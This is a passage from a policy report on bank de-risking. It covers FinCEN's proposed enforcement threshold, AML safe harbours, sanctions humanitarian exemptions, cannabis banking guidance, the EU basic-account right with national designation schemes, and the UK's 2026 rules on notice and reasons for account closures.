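No final rule appears to have come out by early December 2026. The comment period closed on 9 June. The OCC and two other federal agencies proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve did so in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the Federal Reserve's rule and the others as proposals on 26 October. A month later, Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) described FinCEN's other regulations only as proposed earlier in the year. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the programme rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalises it, so there is no evidence yet about how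 banks would respond.

### Whether looser enforcement would let more crime through

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, supports a larger role for FinCEN and wants less de-risking. But FDD argues in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) that the threshold would catch catastrophic breakdowns and miss the targeted evasion that matters most, because a sanctioned company or drug cartel needs only one gap at one bank. It cites a Chinese network that allegedly used fake companies to move $92 million through North Carolina branches of three of the largest American banks between 2022 and 2024, a scheme that could work without any of those banks' programmes collapsing.

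FinCEN replies that banks will spend less effort on trivial matters and more on serious threats. Its summary of the proposal says regulators could still act on "the most serious deficiencies" in implementation. Supporters also point to the industry's compliance costs, which a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) puts at an estimated $59 billion a year. The letter says this burden is no longer connected to results. If much of that money pays for paperwork about harmless customers, a bank could in principle catch more criminals and serve more lawful people on the same budget.

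A bank that saves money on low-risk customers doesn't have to spend it on high-risk ones. Transparency International U.S. points out that a bank can reduce false alarms by improving its monitoring, or by making the software less sensitive and cutting staff. Outsiders see fewer alerts in both cases, so the group asked FinCEN to state that a fall in reports does not by itself show that a programme has improved.

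The Italian research described earlier gives the critics some support. Gara and colleagues found that inspections increased reporting mainly when they led to disciplinary action, so a rule that makes such action rarer could reverse some of that increase. In Takáts's model, by contrast, lower penalties make reports more informative when banks are already reporting nearly everything. Which effect would be larger depends on how defensively American banks report now, and on whether regulators mostly stop punishing clerical errors or also stop punishing bad monitoring.

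FinCEN also needs people to do the work. FDD notes that the agency reportedly lost 11 per cent of its staff in a year, and suggests that hiring should come before the rule.

FDD's proposed amendment shows how hard it is to loosen the rules and still protect the customers who most need protection. It would let supervisors act whenever a bank's programme failed to detect a transaction involving a sanctioned person or a listed terrorist organisation, even if the rest of the programme worked. This would close the gap FDD identifies, but the threshold would not protect a bank against the mistake it most fears when it serves a charity in Syria or a money transmitter in Somalia.

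### A safe harbour for reporting, but not for service

American banks already have a strong statutory safe harbour, but only for reporting possible crimes. Since 1992, a bank that reports someone to the authorities has not been liable to that person under federal law, state law or a contract, either for making the report or for not telling them about it. The safe harbour doesn't stop the government from taking action against the bank.

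The protection is very broad. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), a former employee sued a bank for defamation over what he believed it had written about him in a suspicious activity report. A federal appeals court in New York held that the safe harbour applied whether or not the bank had acted in good faith. Two years earlier, another appeals court had read the statute to require a good-faith suspicion.

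Without the safe harbour, a launderer could threaten to sue any bank that reported him to the police, and small banks might stay silent. But the statute gives no matching protection to a bank that reports its suspicions and keeps the customer. If that customer turns out to be a criminal, an examiner may ask why the bank kept serving someone it had repeatedly reported. The bank owes nothing for reporting an honest customer, and its account contract usually lets it close the account on notice. The safest course for the bank is therefore to report the customer and then close the account.

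Takáts wanted weak reports to cost banks more, but the safe harbour removes one of the few costs such reports could carry. That trade-off may still be worthwhile for investigators, but it makes lawful customers more likely to lose their accounts if their bank closes accounts after a set number of reports.

Congress protected continued service in one situation, when investigators send a bank a "keep open" request for a suspect's account so that they can trace the money. In its 2007 guidance, FinCEN told banks to ask for such requests in writing, with a stated purpose and a duration of no more than six months, but left the decision to the bank. Banks worried that an examiner who didn't know about the investigation might later criticise them for keeping the account.

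The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 addressed that worry. A bank that keeps an account open at an agency's request, and within the terms of that request, is not liable under the anti-money-laundering statute for doing so, and regulators can't take adverse supervisory action solely because it complied. A federal agency must notify FinCEN before making the request, while a state or local agency needs FinCEN's agreement. The bank must still file its reports, and the protection doesn't cover anything it did before the request or after the request expires.

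Legislators can evidently write a safe harbour for serving a risky customer when they want the account to stay open. But the keep-open safe harbour applies to customers under police investigation. A money transmitter under no suspicion can't seek a keep-open request, so its bank gets no equivalent assurance.

### Humanitarian exemptions

In December 2022, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 2664, which contains the humanitarian exemption that FATF later adopted. Under it, providing or processing money and goods needed for humanitarian aid or basic human needs does not violate the Council's asset freezes. The exemption covers aid by UN bodies, international organisations and certain humanitarian groups, including non-governmental organisations that take part in UN-coordinated relief plans, along with their partners. For the sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State, it was originally limited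 to two years, but the Council made it permanent in December 2024.

The resolution doesn't override sanctions that countries impose on their own. Later in December 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added matching general licences to many of its sanctions programmes. A general licence lets anyone who meets its conditions carry out a type of transaction without applying for permission. OFAC's licences cover official work by the UN and other international bodies, supplies of food and medicine, and non-profit projects such as relief, education and non-commercial development.

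Suppose a charity can't unload wheat without paying a port fee to an authority under sanctions. Without an exemption, a bank that processes the payment may break the law, however carefully it has checked the charity. If a licence covers the fee, the bank can process the payment lawfully.

The bank still has to decide whether the payment qualifies. The licences for non-profit projects generally do not allow a transfer that the bank knows, or has reason to know, is meant for a sanctioned person, except for payments such as taxes, permit fees and utility bills. The separate American crime of giving material support to a terrorist organisation also still applies. A payment may pass through banks in several countries, and each bank must be satisfied that its own country's law permits it.

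Evidence on how banks responded is thin, but it suggests that licences alone were not enough. By February 2022, after the Taliban took power, the United States had issued broad licences for aid and other dealings with Afghanistan. The UN nevertheless flew in at least $2.9 billion in banknotes between the takeover and the summer of 2024, according to SIGAR, the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. Afghanistan is an extreme case, because its central bank had lost access to its foreign reserves and few foreign banks wanted to deal with the country for any purpose. The shipments show that aid agencies could not rely on the ordinary banking system, but they do not show how much worse things would have been without the licences.

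The British charity survey described earlier appeared after the resolution, but it didn't isolate payments that the exemptions cover, so it can't show whether they reduced delays and refusals. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare delays and refusals before and after December 2022 for charities working in places under sanctions, and no such study appears to exist. The exemptions should reduce a bank's legal risk, but they do little to reduce the cost of checking a charity's partners in a war zone, so a charity that pays low fees and sends unusual payments may still lose the bank money.

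### Comfort for banks that served cannabis businesses

By early 2014, several American states had legalised cannabis, but selling it remained a federal crime, so a bank that took a licensed shop's deposits could be handling criminal proceeds. In February, FinCEN offered banks reassurance by explaining how they could serve such shops in line with their anti-money-laundering duties. On the same day, the Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo to focus on eight priorities, such as preventing sales to minors and keeping profits from gangs.

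The guidance gave banks an unusually specific list of things to do. A bank should check the shop's state licence, read its licence application, learn what normal activity looks like and watch for warning signs. It must then file one of three kinds of suspicious activity report:

- "marijuana limited", if the shop appeared to comply with state law and avoid the eight priorities
- "marijuana priority", if it did not appear to
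- "marijuana termination", if the bank was ending the relationship

A bank that kept a compliant shop as a customer had to keep filing reports on it, roughly every three or four months. Here, reporting became a routine part of serving the customer instead of a step towards closing the account.

None of this changed the law, and a bank that followed the guidance exactly could still be prosecuted. The government could also withdraw its assurances. In January 2018 Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the Justice Department's memos, although FinCEN left its own guidance in place.

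Some banks accepted the offer. FinCEN counted 105 banks and credit unions serving cannabis businesses in August 2014, about 400 around the time Sessions acted, and 684 at the end of 2020, or about 7 per cent of American banks and credit unions. The counts come from reports that banks filed, so they don't show how many shops each bank served or turned away. The spread of legalisation also contributed to the increase by giving banks more potential customers.

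The number of banks serving cannabis shops kept rising after Sessions withdrew the memos, which suggests that formal assurance from prosecutors was not the only thing that mattered. By then, prosecutors had mostly left banks alone for several years. Banks could also charge the shops high monthly fees, because the shops had few alternatives and a lot of cash to deposit.

FinCEN's guidance on money transmitters, issued nine months after the cannabis guidance, doesn't seem to have attracted banks in the same way. A bank could check a cannabis shop's state licence and visit its premises, but it would never meet the people abroad who received a transmitter's money. The cannabis guidance was also more specific about what a bank should do. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other.

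### Certainty, breadth and cost

| Measure | How firmly a bank can rely on it | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN's proposed threshold | A binding limit if FinCEN finalises it, but with vague terms and no effect on prosecutors | Failures in implementing a bank's programme, whichever customers are involved | Regulators may act too late on bad monitoring |
| Reporting safe harbour | A statute that protects firmly against private lawsuits | Reports, but not continued service | More weak reports about lawful people |
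| Humanitarian exemptions | Binding law for payments that qualify | Aid and related work | Some money or goods may reach sanctioned groups |
| Cannabis guidance | A statement of policy that officials can withdraw | Businesses operating under state cannabis laws | Frequent reports and checks, which customers help pay for |

FinCEN's threshold is the broadest measure and one of the least certain. It has to cover every customer of every bank, so it relies on words such as "significant", whereas the Security Council could describe aid payments fairly precisely and then make them lawful. A narrow exemption will usually give a bank more confidence, but it helps only customers whom legislators have thought of and are willing to name. A used-clothing exporter on the Mexican border had no advocates comparable to the governments and the UN that argued for charities.

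None of the four measures makes it more expensive to refuse a customer. They can make a lawful customer less risky to serve, which should be enough for a bank to accept one who was already close to being profitable. They do not help a customer whose account earns the bank less than the checks cost, unless they also make the checks cheaper.

Cannabis banking suggests that a list of practical steps can bring some banks into a market even without legal protection. A statute could combine such a list with firm legal protection like that of the humanitarian exemptions. The SAFE Banking Act would have partly done this by barring federal regulators from penalising a bank merely for serving a cannabis business that complied with state law. The House of Representatives passed versions of it seven times between 2019 and 2022, but the Senate passed none of them.

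## The right to a basic bank account

Safe harbours and exemptions make lawful customers safer for a bank to serve, but the bank can still refuse them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/92/EU* (2014), known as the Payment Accounts Directive, limits that freedom in the European Union (EU) by giving individuals a right to a basic payment account. Each member state had to put this right into its own law, so the details vary.

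### From application to closure

The right belongs to consumers, meaning people who want an account for private rather than business purposes. Anyone legally resident in the EU qualifies, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. So do people without a residence permit whom the state can't expel for legal or practical reasons. An applicant may choose a bank in another member state, though that state can require them to show a genuine interest in having an account there. Not every bank has to offer basic accounts, as long as enough do to serve everyone.

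The customer must be able to deposit money, withdraw cash, pay by card or direct debit, and make transfers. The bank can't limit the number of these transactions, and it may charge only a reasonable fee, if any. The directive gives no right to an overdraft, and it guarantees withdrawals and payments only within the EU. A Somali refugee in Sweden can therefore use the account for wages and rent but has no right to send money to Somalia from it.

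Once the bank has a complete application, it has ten business days to open the account or refuse. The time limit doesn't start while the bank is still waiting for a document. The directive allows refusal on three kinds of ground:

- The bank must refuse if opening the account would break the rules on money laundering or terrorist financing.
- If national law permits, the bank may refuse someone who already has a suitable account in the country, unless that person has had notice that it will close.
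- A member state may add a few specific grounds, for example to stop people abusing the right.

A bank that refuses must immediately give the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain. It may withhold the reason if disclosure would conflict with national security, public policy or AML law.

A bank can close a basic account if the customer deliberately used it for something illegal, gave false information to get it, left it unused for two years, opened another suitable account in the country, or is no longer legally resident in the EU. Member states may add limited grounds to prevent abuse. The bank must usually give two months' notice and its reasons, but it can close the account immediately for illegal use or false information.

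Neither unprofitability nor a mere suspicion of crime is on this list. But AML law requires a bank to end a customer relationship when it can't complete its checks. If a customer stops answering questions, the bank may seem to break the basic-account rules by closing the account and AML law by keeping it open.

### What the money-laundering exception allows

The directive's preamble is meant to stop banks from misusing the first ground for refusal. According to Mondaq (2026), which publishes law firms' briefings, under the preamble banks must not use AML rules as a pretext for rejecting less profitable customers, and costly or difficult checks don't justify a refusal. In the earlier inequality, a high k, the cost of review, is therefore not a valid reason to refuse.

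A bank may still refuse to open a basic account because it thinks the customer is too risky to serve lawfully. The bank makes that judgement first, and it faces consequences for a wrong refusal only if the customer challenges the decision and wins.

In the worked example where a review costs $3,000, the bank loses $500 on each customer it serves. If each successful challenge to a refusal costs it $10,000, the bank still does better by refusing everyone unless more than one in 20 of those customers challenges the refusal and wins. Few will do so if the bank can lawfully keep its reasons secret.

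How much the exception matters depends on why banks refuse people. Officiële bekendmakingen's *Juridisch kader en ervaringen in andere landen*, a Dutch finance ministry paper, attributes 82 per cent of refusals of business customers in 2021 to reasons other than AML law. A later ministry note, published by the Dutch Senate as Eerste Kamer (2025), concludes that a basic account mainly helps customers whom banks refuse for those other reasons. If the Dutch figures are typical, a right to an account could help many people even with a wide AML exception. But the other reasons include commercial ones, which may reflect the cost of AML checks, so AML law could account for more than the remaining 18 per cent of refusals.

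In June 2026 the EU's highest court narrowed the exception. A Slovenian bank had refused a basic account in 2022 to a man on the US Treasury's sanctions list. No court had convicted him of the offence behind the listing, and neither the UN, the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banking services* (2026), a press release on the case known as *Jenec*, explains that a foreign listing may count as a risk factor but isn't enough on its own to justify a refusal. The bank must assess the individual and may refuse only if it finds that it can't manage the risk through measures proportionate to its nature and size.

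This makes FATF's advice to judge customers case by case legally enforceable, at least for basic accounts. Chambers' legal commentary *Jenec* points out that a bank will probably lose if its file records only that the customer is on an American list. But it also says that a bank's dependence on correspondent banks and dollar payments may affect its assessment. A small Slovenian bank could honestly conclude that one customer puts its access to dollars at risk. The ruling also came four years after the refusal, and the Slovenian court still had to apply it.

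Others are already applying the ruling beyond basic accounts. Florius, the mortgage arm of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, wanted a trader who had never missed an instalment to repay his whole mortgage because it was not satisfied with his answers about cash receipts and payments from Saudi Arabia. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Florius wilde hypotheek opeisen van klant die altijd netjes betaalde* reports that Kifid, the Dutch financial complaints body, sided with him. Kifid took the European ruling to mean that a bank may drop a customer only as a last resort, after considering lighter measures. The trader had chosen the non-binding procedure, so neither side was obliged to follow the decision.

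### Limiting the account instead of refusing it

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank regulation across the EU, had worked on those lighter measures before the ruling. In an opinion of January 2022, it warned that unjustified de-risking shut lawful customers out of the financial system, and asked EU legislators to clarify how the right to a basic account fits with AML duties. Its guidelines of March 2023 then told banks to consider ways of reducing a customer's risk before refusing them. A bank can watch the account more closely, or limit what the customer can do with it. The EBA's suggested limits include:

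- no overdraft or other credit
- a cap on monthly turnover, unless the customer can justify more
- limits on transfers between individuals
- limits on payments to and from countries outside the EU
- limits on deposits from people the bank hasn't identified
- no cash withdrawals outside the EU

Suppose an asylum seeker has an unusual identity document and expects to receive €500 a month in benefits. A bank that offers a full account has to consider everything the customer might do with it. If the bank instead caps monthly turnover at €1,000 and blocks transfers outside the EU, a launderer could do much less harm with the account, and the bank would have few enough unusual payments to check by hand. The Court of Justice accepted the first of these points in *Jenec*, where it said that the limited uses of a basic account reduce the risk.

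The guidelines also tell banks to record their reasons for refusing a customer and accept alternative identity documents where the law allows it. A second set, published at the same time, explains how to assess charities. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow EBA guidelines, but a supervisor can decline to comply if it explains why.

A bank can also misuse limits by imposing them on a whole nationality without looking at anyone's circumstances, which is a milder form of de-risking. The directive prevents the worst of this for basic accounts, because a bank can't remove the services the directive guarantees. But it protects the number of payments, not their size, so a low turnover cap could leave someone unable to receive a full salary.

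Some national rules now go further. According to Chambers, a 2025 directive from the Central Bank of Cyprus says that institutions should not apply their policies in a way that leads them to refuse whole categories of customers. Institutions must document their decisions and consider other ways to reduce the risk.

The EU has also rewritten its AML law in a regulation that will apply from July 2027. Banks must still turn away customers they can't check, but they must record the decision and the reasons for it. By the same date, the EBA and AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, must issue joint guidelines on how to meet AML duties while offering basic accounts, including to the customers most affected by de-risking. AMLA started work in July 2025 and took over the EBA's AML role at the start of 2026. The joint guidelines could settle whether a bank that limits an account sensibly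 has done enough, which the 2023 guidelines could not.

### Four ways to get a bank to open the account

| Scheme | Who can use it | What a refused customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| France | Individuals, companies and associations | Ask the central bank to designate a bank |
| Germany | Individuals | Ask the financial supervisor to order the bank to open the account |
| Belgium's business scheme | Businesses, non-profits and other organisations | After three refusals, ask a government chamber to designate a bank |
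| United Kingdom | Individuals | Apply to another designated bank, or complain to the bank and then the ombudsman |

France has had a right to a bank account since 1984. A customer can invoke it after one refusal, and a bank's failure to reply within 15 days counts as a refusal. The central bank, the Banque de France, then has one working day to designate a bank near the customer's home. It takes market share into account, so no single bank should end up with all the customers other banks have refused. The designated bank must open the account within three working days of receiving a complete file and provide the basic services free to individuals.

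The Observatoire de l'inclusion bancaire monitors access to banking in France. Its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) counts 23,289 designations in 2025, of which 19,801 were for individuals. Banks opened 16,129 accounts for individuals under the scheme, so nearly one in five of those designations did not lead to an account. Some applicants may have lost interest or found an account elsewhere. But the Banque de France also dealt with 10,000 problems that arose after a designation, very often over the documents a bank wanted for its AML checks. The exception can therefore delay an account even when the central bank has chosen the bank.

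Accounts are taking longer to open. In a 2024 survey of people who had used the scheme, only 48 per cent of accounts were open three weeks after the designation, down from 62 per cent a year earlier. Forty-eight per cent of applicants had trouble getting a refusal letter from the first bank. People who get an account tend to keep it. At the end of 2025 France had 180,024 active accounts opened under the scheme, and two-thirds of them were more than four years old. Designations have fallen by 66 per cent since 2015, but the Observatoire links this to the growth of other payment accounts that people can open quickly.

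According to FIM-Portal's official guide, *Basic payment account*, a consumer in Germany can turn to BaFin, the financial supervisor, if a bank rejects or ignores an application for a basic account. The procedure is free apart from the consumer's own expenses. If the refusal was unlawful, BaFin can order the bank to open the account. BaFin also supervises the bank's anti-money-laundering controls, so its order should reassure a bank that fears criticism for accepting the customer. The bank must still monitor the account properly.

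Belgium created its business scheme through a 2020 law. FPS Economy, the country's economy ministry, says a business must first collect three refusals, or two refusals and a closure. It then applies to a Chamber of Basic Banking Services, which passes the file to the financial intelligence unit. The Chamber rejects applicants with certain recent convictions or whose directors are under sanctions. Otherwise, it has 60 days to designate one of the large banks that must take part (there were six in 2024). That bank has 45 days to provide the account and can take up to 30 more. A business could therefore wait four and a half months after the Chamber admits its application, not counting the time FPS Economy allows separately for the AML investigation.

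The designated bank can still refuse on AML grounds, and it doesn't have to give its reasons. Lawyers at LegalNews.be expected banks to make considerable use of that exemption. In the first year, from February 2023, about 330 businesses applied. The Chamber decided 200 cases and approved 112, according to the Dutch ministry paper in Officiële bekendmakingen. The paper doesn't report how many of those 112 businesses then got an account. Belgian officials said the groups that used to have trouble now had less or none, but according to the paper it was too early to judge.

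The United Kingdom kept its version of the directive after leaving the EU. The Treasury designates large banks, originally nine, that must offer free basic accounts to eligible residents. These banks must refuse anyone whose account would breach AML law, and immigration law bars them from opening accounts for certain people who are in the country unlawfully. Britain had about seven million basic accounts in the early 2020s, roughly forty times the French figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the British one includes accounts that banks opened on request, while the French one counts only accounts opened after a refusal and a designation.

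No reliable comparison exists for the whole EU. The European Commission's second report on the directive concluded that gaps and differences in national data made it hard to tell how much consumers had benefited, according to A&O Shearman's *EC publishes second report on assembling payment account data under PAD* (2025). Smaller studies suggest that many people never reach the stage of a formal refusal. Kosmo's *Schlechte Bonität?* describes a test in which an Austrian workers' organisation sent someone posing as an unemployed customer to ten banks in Vienna. Four refused the customer an ordinary account and didn't mention the basic one. In Spain, Banco de España's *Financial Inclusion Report 2025* counted fewer than one basic account for every eight irregular immigrants, though many of them may have no right to one under the directive.

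### Whether the right makes banks serve criminals

A bank ordered to accept customers will accept some launderers, as will any bank that opens accounts, because checks are imperfect. The directive doesn't make a bank keep a customer it finds using the account for crime, and it requires the bank to refuse an account if opening it would break anti-money-laundering law. The harder cases involve people with a bad record who may now be acting lawfully.

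In 2026 a Dutch judge ordered ABN AMRO to keep a tax adviser it wanted to drop as a customer, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *ABN AMRO moet bankrelatie met omstreden Haagse belastingadviseur voortzetten* (2026). The adviser had helped thousands of business owners set up foreign companies. A court had convicted him in 2013 of habitual money laundering, over events in 2006, and another had acquitted him of bankruptcy fraud. In 2024 a regulator fined him for breaches of anti-money-laundering law at his advisory group, though it later cut the fine from €36,000 to €1,080. A cautious banker could reasonably dislike the ruling, but the alternative is to let banks decide how long a conviction should keep someone out of ordinary economic life.

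Dutch consumers convicted of money laundering, fraud or forgery can lose the statutory right to a basic account. Under a voluntary agreement from 2001, however, five banks offer them a separate account if they live in the country and can prove their identity. These banks evidently think they can contain the risk. Transactions through these restricted accounts also leave records that investigators can follow.

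Basic accounts can still be misused. Criminals recruit ordinary account holders to pass on stolen money, and a basic account is enough for that. Nobody seems to have measured whether accounts that banks are required to open are misused more often than others. Without that figure, the case for the right depends on how well banks limit and monitor these accounts, and it is strongest for people with small, predictable incomes.

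### Businesses, charities and money transmitters

A second, more damaging objection is that the directive covers only consumers, while most of the customers described earlier as losing their accounts were organisations. In Sweden, Realtid's *När banker säger nej* reports that banks have turned away hairdressers, second-hand shops and currency exchangers. The Swedish supervisor says that a higher risk doesn't automatically justify refusal, but new rules on how to balance the two duties can't take effect before the second half of 2027. An association of small firms wants a legal right to basic payment services in the meantime.

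The Netherlands is further along, because its Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a bank's duty of care can require it to give a business an account. AML law still takes precedence, but the bank has to show that it applies. Rabobank lost a case in June 2026 after it tried to drop a small tax and bookkeeping firm that investigators had questioned about a client network suspected of mortgage fraud. The judge found that the firm had cooperated enough and that Rabobank hadn't shown that it couldn't meet its AML duties, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Rechter fluit Rabobank terug over beëindiging bankrelatie met belastingadvies- en administratiekantoor* (2026).

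Suing for an account takes money and time, and the business may still lose. In February 2026 the Dutch lower house therefore voted to give businesses, associations and foundations a statutory right to a basic account. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Ondernemers krijgen recht op betaalrekening, maar voegt het wat toe?* (2026) reports that the banks' association asked which firms this would help, since banks could still refuse over laundering risk, sanctions or dishonest management. The 82 per cent figure suggests an answer, but the association's doubts are fair for cash-heavy trades. The bill was before the Senate at the end of March.

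Belgium's treatment of diamond dealers is an example of how a limited account for a risky business can work. AWDC's *Basic banking service for enterprises* (2025), a guide from the Antwerp diamond industry's trade body, lists the conditions. A dealer must prove its registration, complete AML training, and never use cash to buy or sell diamonds. The bank can ask for an invoice for any transaction above €5,000, and for smaller payments to the same party that add up to more than €5,000 in a month or €20,000 in a year. Dollar accounts are available, but without cash deposits or withdrawals. The dealer provides much of the proof that its trade is lawful, which makes the account cheaper for the bank to check.

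The scheme's cap on fees is a weakness. A designated bank may charge a Belgian business no more than €420 a year, before any adjustment for inflation. The cap protects small firms from fees meant to drive them away, but it can't cover compliance checks that cost thousands of euros. American banks charged some money transmitters a monthly compliance fee larger than the Belgian annual cap. A bank that has to serve such a customer at a loss has a strong motive to find an AML ground for refusing it.

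The limits that make a consumer's account safe would make an account useless to many of these organisations. A charity working in Syria needs to pay people outside the EU, and a money transmitter could not operate under caps on turnover and foreign payments. EU payments law gives licensed payment firms, including most money transmitters, a separate claim to bank accounts on objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate terms, and those accounts must be extensive enough for the firms to work efficiently. A bank that refuses such a firm must give its reasons to the regulator. But the law does not designate a bank that must accept the firm, so a transmitter can be left without an account if every bank has good reasons for refusing it.

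## Notice, reasons, appeals and fair-access rules

Even where no bank has to offer a business an account, how a bank turns the business away matters. Enough notice gives the owner time to find another bank, and a clear reason lets the owner correct a mistake or appeal. Britain began to require more of both in April 2026. American lawmakers and regulators have instead tried to forbid certain reasons for refusing and to make banks assess each customer individually.

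### The Farage dispute and the British rules

Coutts closed the accounts of Nigel Farage, a leading Brexit campaigner, in 2023. The first reports were that he was not wealthy enough for the bank, but it later came out that Coutts had also noted a "reputational risk" and raised concerns about his political views (Kubiak, 2024, *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*). Alison Rose, who ran Coutts's parent company NatWest, had to step down that July after admitting she had discussed his account with the BBC (City A.M., *Surge in ‘debanking’ complaints following Farage-Natwest scandal*). An independent review criticised how the bank had communicated with him, and the two sides reportedly settled in March 2025.

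The Treasury had already finished collecting evidence on payments law when the dispute broke out, and it announced its reforms in July 2023, while the story was still in the news. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) took effect on 28 April 2026, as Starling Insights' *ICYMI* (2026) confirms. Banks must now give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months, before closing an open-ended account. They must explain their reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. The notice must also include instructions for complaining to the bank and, where the customer has that right, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms free of charge. British payments law had not previously required banks to give reasons for closing an ordinary account, although EU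 law already required written reasons for closing a basic one.

The new rules cover only accounts opened on or after 28 April. A bank can still close an older account with two months' notice and no explanation, if the contract allows it. Some banks are going further than they must. NatWest has told customers that from 1 October 2026 it will give 90 days' notice on older accounts too, according to Polish Express' *NatWest wysyła maile o zamknięciu konta. O co chodzi?*

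Businesses above a certain size can also agree to give up the protection. London Business News' *Why small firms can still lose their bank accounts* points out that a firm with 15 staff may have agreed to this in its account terms, perhaps without noticing. Consumers, charities, and firms that have fewer than ten staff and a small turnover or balance sheet generally keep it.

The 90-day rule doesn't help people whose applications a bank rejects. Only applicants for basic accounts gained a right to a more detailed explanation. Pawnbrokers, for example, still had trouble opening new accounts even after their trade association worked with the banks on crime concerns and reported fewer closures. A bank can leave a trade quietly by keeping its existing customers and accepting no new ones.

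### When a bank can close an account without warning

A British bank doesn't have to give any notice or reason if:

- it can't complete the customer checks that AML law requires
- it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with serious crime
- it reasonably believes that the customer probably broke the law in supplying goods or services to someone else, and used the account to do it
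- immigration law requires the closure
- a regulator or minister orders it

"Serious crime" covers a long statutory list that includes money laundering, fraud and drug trafficking. If the customer has committed certain harassment or public order offences against bank staff, or got the account by giving false information, the bank must send a notice with reasons but doesn't have to wait 90 days. Any conflicting legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off a suspect, overrides the notice rules.

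The Treasury originally planned a narrower exception for serious crime. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) explains that the first draft required a bank to reasonably believe that a crime was involved. Financial firms objected that this was too hard to meet, given the lower thresholds elsewhere in financial crime law, and the Treasury lowered the requirement to reasonable grounds to suspect.

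Suppose a café deposits most of its takings as cash. If the bank decides it no longer wants to serve cash businesses, it has to tell the owner and wait 90 days before closing the account. But it can close the account immediately, without explaining, if its staff have reasonable grounds to suspect that the cash comes from drug dealing, or if the owner doesn't send the documents the bank needs to finish its checks. Three months' warning would give a launderer time to move the money. However, an honest owner under suspicion also gets no warning or reason, despite having the most to gain from an explanation.

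HSBC's 2014 letter to the Finsbury Park Mosque, which cited only the bank's "risk appetite", would probably be too vague for the new rules. But if HSBC had relied on the database that listed the mosque under terrorism, the serious crime exception might have allowed it to send no letter.

The rules don't require a good reason, so a bank can still close an account because the customer makes it too little money, if it is honest about this. London Business News reports that the FCA has warned senior managers of serious consequences if they give customers misleading reasons.

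The Treasury expects the changes to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years, for learning the new rules and updating procedures and systems. A bank must pay for this however many accounts it closes, so the expense gives it no reason to keep a customer. Only the costs that come with each closure, such as running the account for another month and dealing with a complaint, could give it one.

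### What the closure and complaint figures count

| Financial year | Customer relationships ended over financial crime | Complaints to the ombudsman about closures | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016/17 | 45,091 | – | – |
| 2022/23 | 317,290 | 2,683 | 27% |
| 2023/24 | 408,218 | 3,858 | 36% |
| 2024/25 | 453,230 | about 4,000 | Not published |

The first column, from the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), counts the customer relationships that about 243 banks reported ending mainly because of financial crime. People often misread it as the number of bank accounts closed in Britain, as Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* does, but the FCA doesn't routinely collect that number. In the first year, the FCA asked banks only to do their best while they built the systems to count, so the 2016/17 figure may be too low and the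 tenfold rise since then overstated. The number has still more than doubled since 2018/19, when it was 189,801.

Not all of these closures are de-risking. Many of the customers presumably committed fraud or let criminals use their accounts, and the FCA's definition includes customers who cheated the benefits system. The figures also miss some de-risking. If a bank drops a pawnbroker because the checks cost too much, its staff may record a commercial reason. The count also leaves out customers whom the bank refused to take on.

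Figures on business accounts are also hard to interpret. Eight large banks closed just under 142,000 small-business accounts in one year, according to City A.M.'s *Business ‘debanking’ complaints nearly double in a year*. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says the main reasons for closures are crime concerns, incomplete checks and dormant accounts. Some of the 142,000 accounts may have belonged to businesses that had stopped trading, but the number is unknown.

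The FCA came closer to identifying de-risking when it read banks' policies and samples of their files. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) lists inactivity and financial crime as by far the most common reasons for closing or refusing an account. But some of the crime concerns were "non-specific", meaning that a bank was generally worried about a group of customers or about the cost of checking them. Banks often treated pawnbrokers, defence companies and adult entertainment businesses as higher-risk or ineligible. Several told the FCA that they would in theory accept adult entertainment businesses, but turned them away in practice.

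The FCA couldn't measure how often this happened, because many banks didn't record a customer's trade and some filed large numbers of refusals under "other". The FCA also found no evidence that banks had closed accounts over political views, though it warned that the poor records limited this conclusion. In its first review, *UK Payment Accounts*, banks had attributed only four closures and four complaints to a customer's opinions, and most of these turned out to involve behaviour such as racist language towards staff. On the FCA's evidence, the dispute that hastened the British rules was unusual, but the rules require the same notice for a café owner as for a politician.

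Complaints to the ombudsman cover every sort of account closure. Of the 3,858 in 2023/24, only 705 involved suspected financial crime or a politically exposed person (someone in a prominent public position, or a relative or associate). The 705 were almost three times as many as in 2020/21. Kubiak reports that the ombudsman attributed the overall rise in complaints to possible changes in banks' practices and to the publicity.

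The Financial Ombudsman Service found for the customer in 36 per cent of account closure cases in 2023/24, up from 27 per cent or less in each of the three previous years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024). That is close to the 34 per cent for complaints of all kinds in 2024/25, reported in the ombudsman's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The closure figure covers only customers who complained to their bank first and then went to the ombudsman, which thinks that banks settle most complaints themselves.

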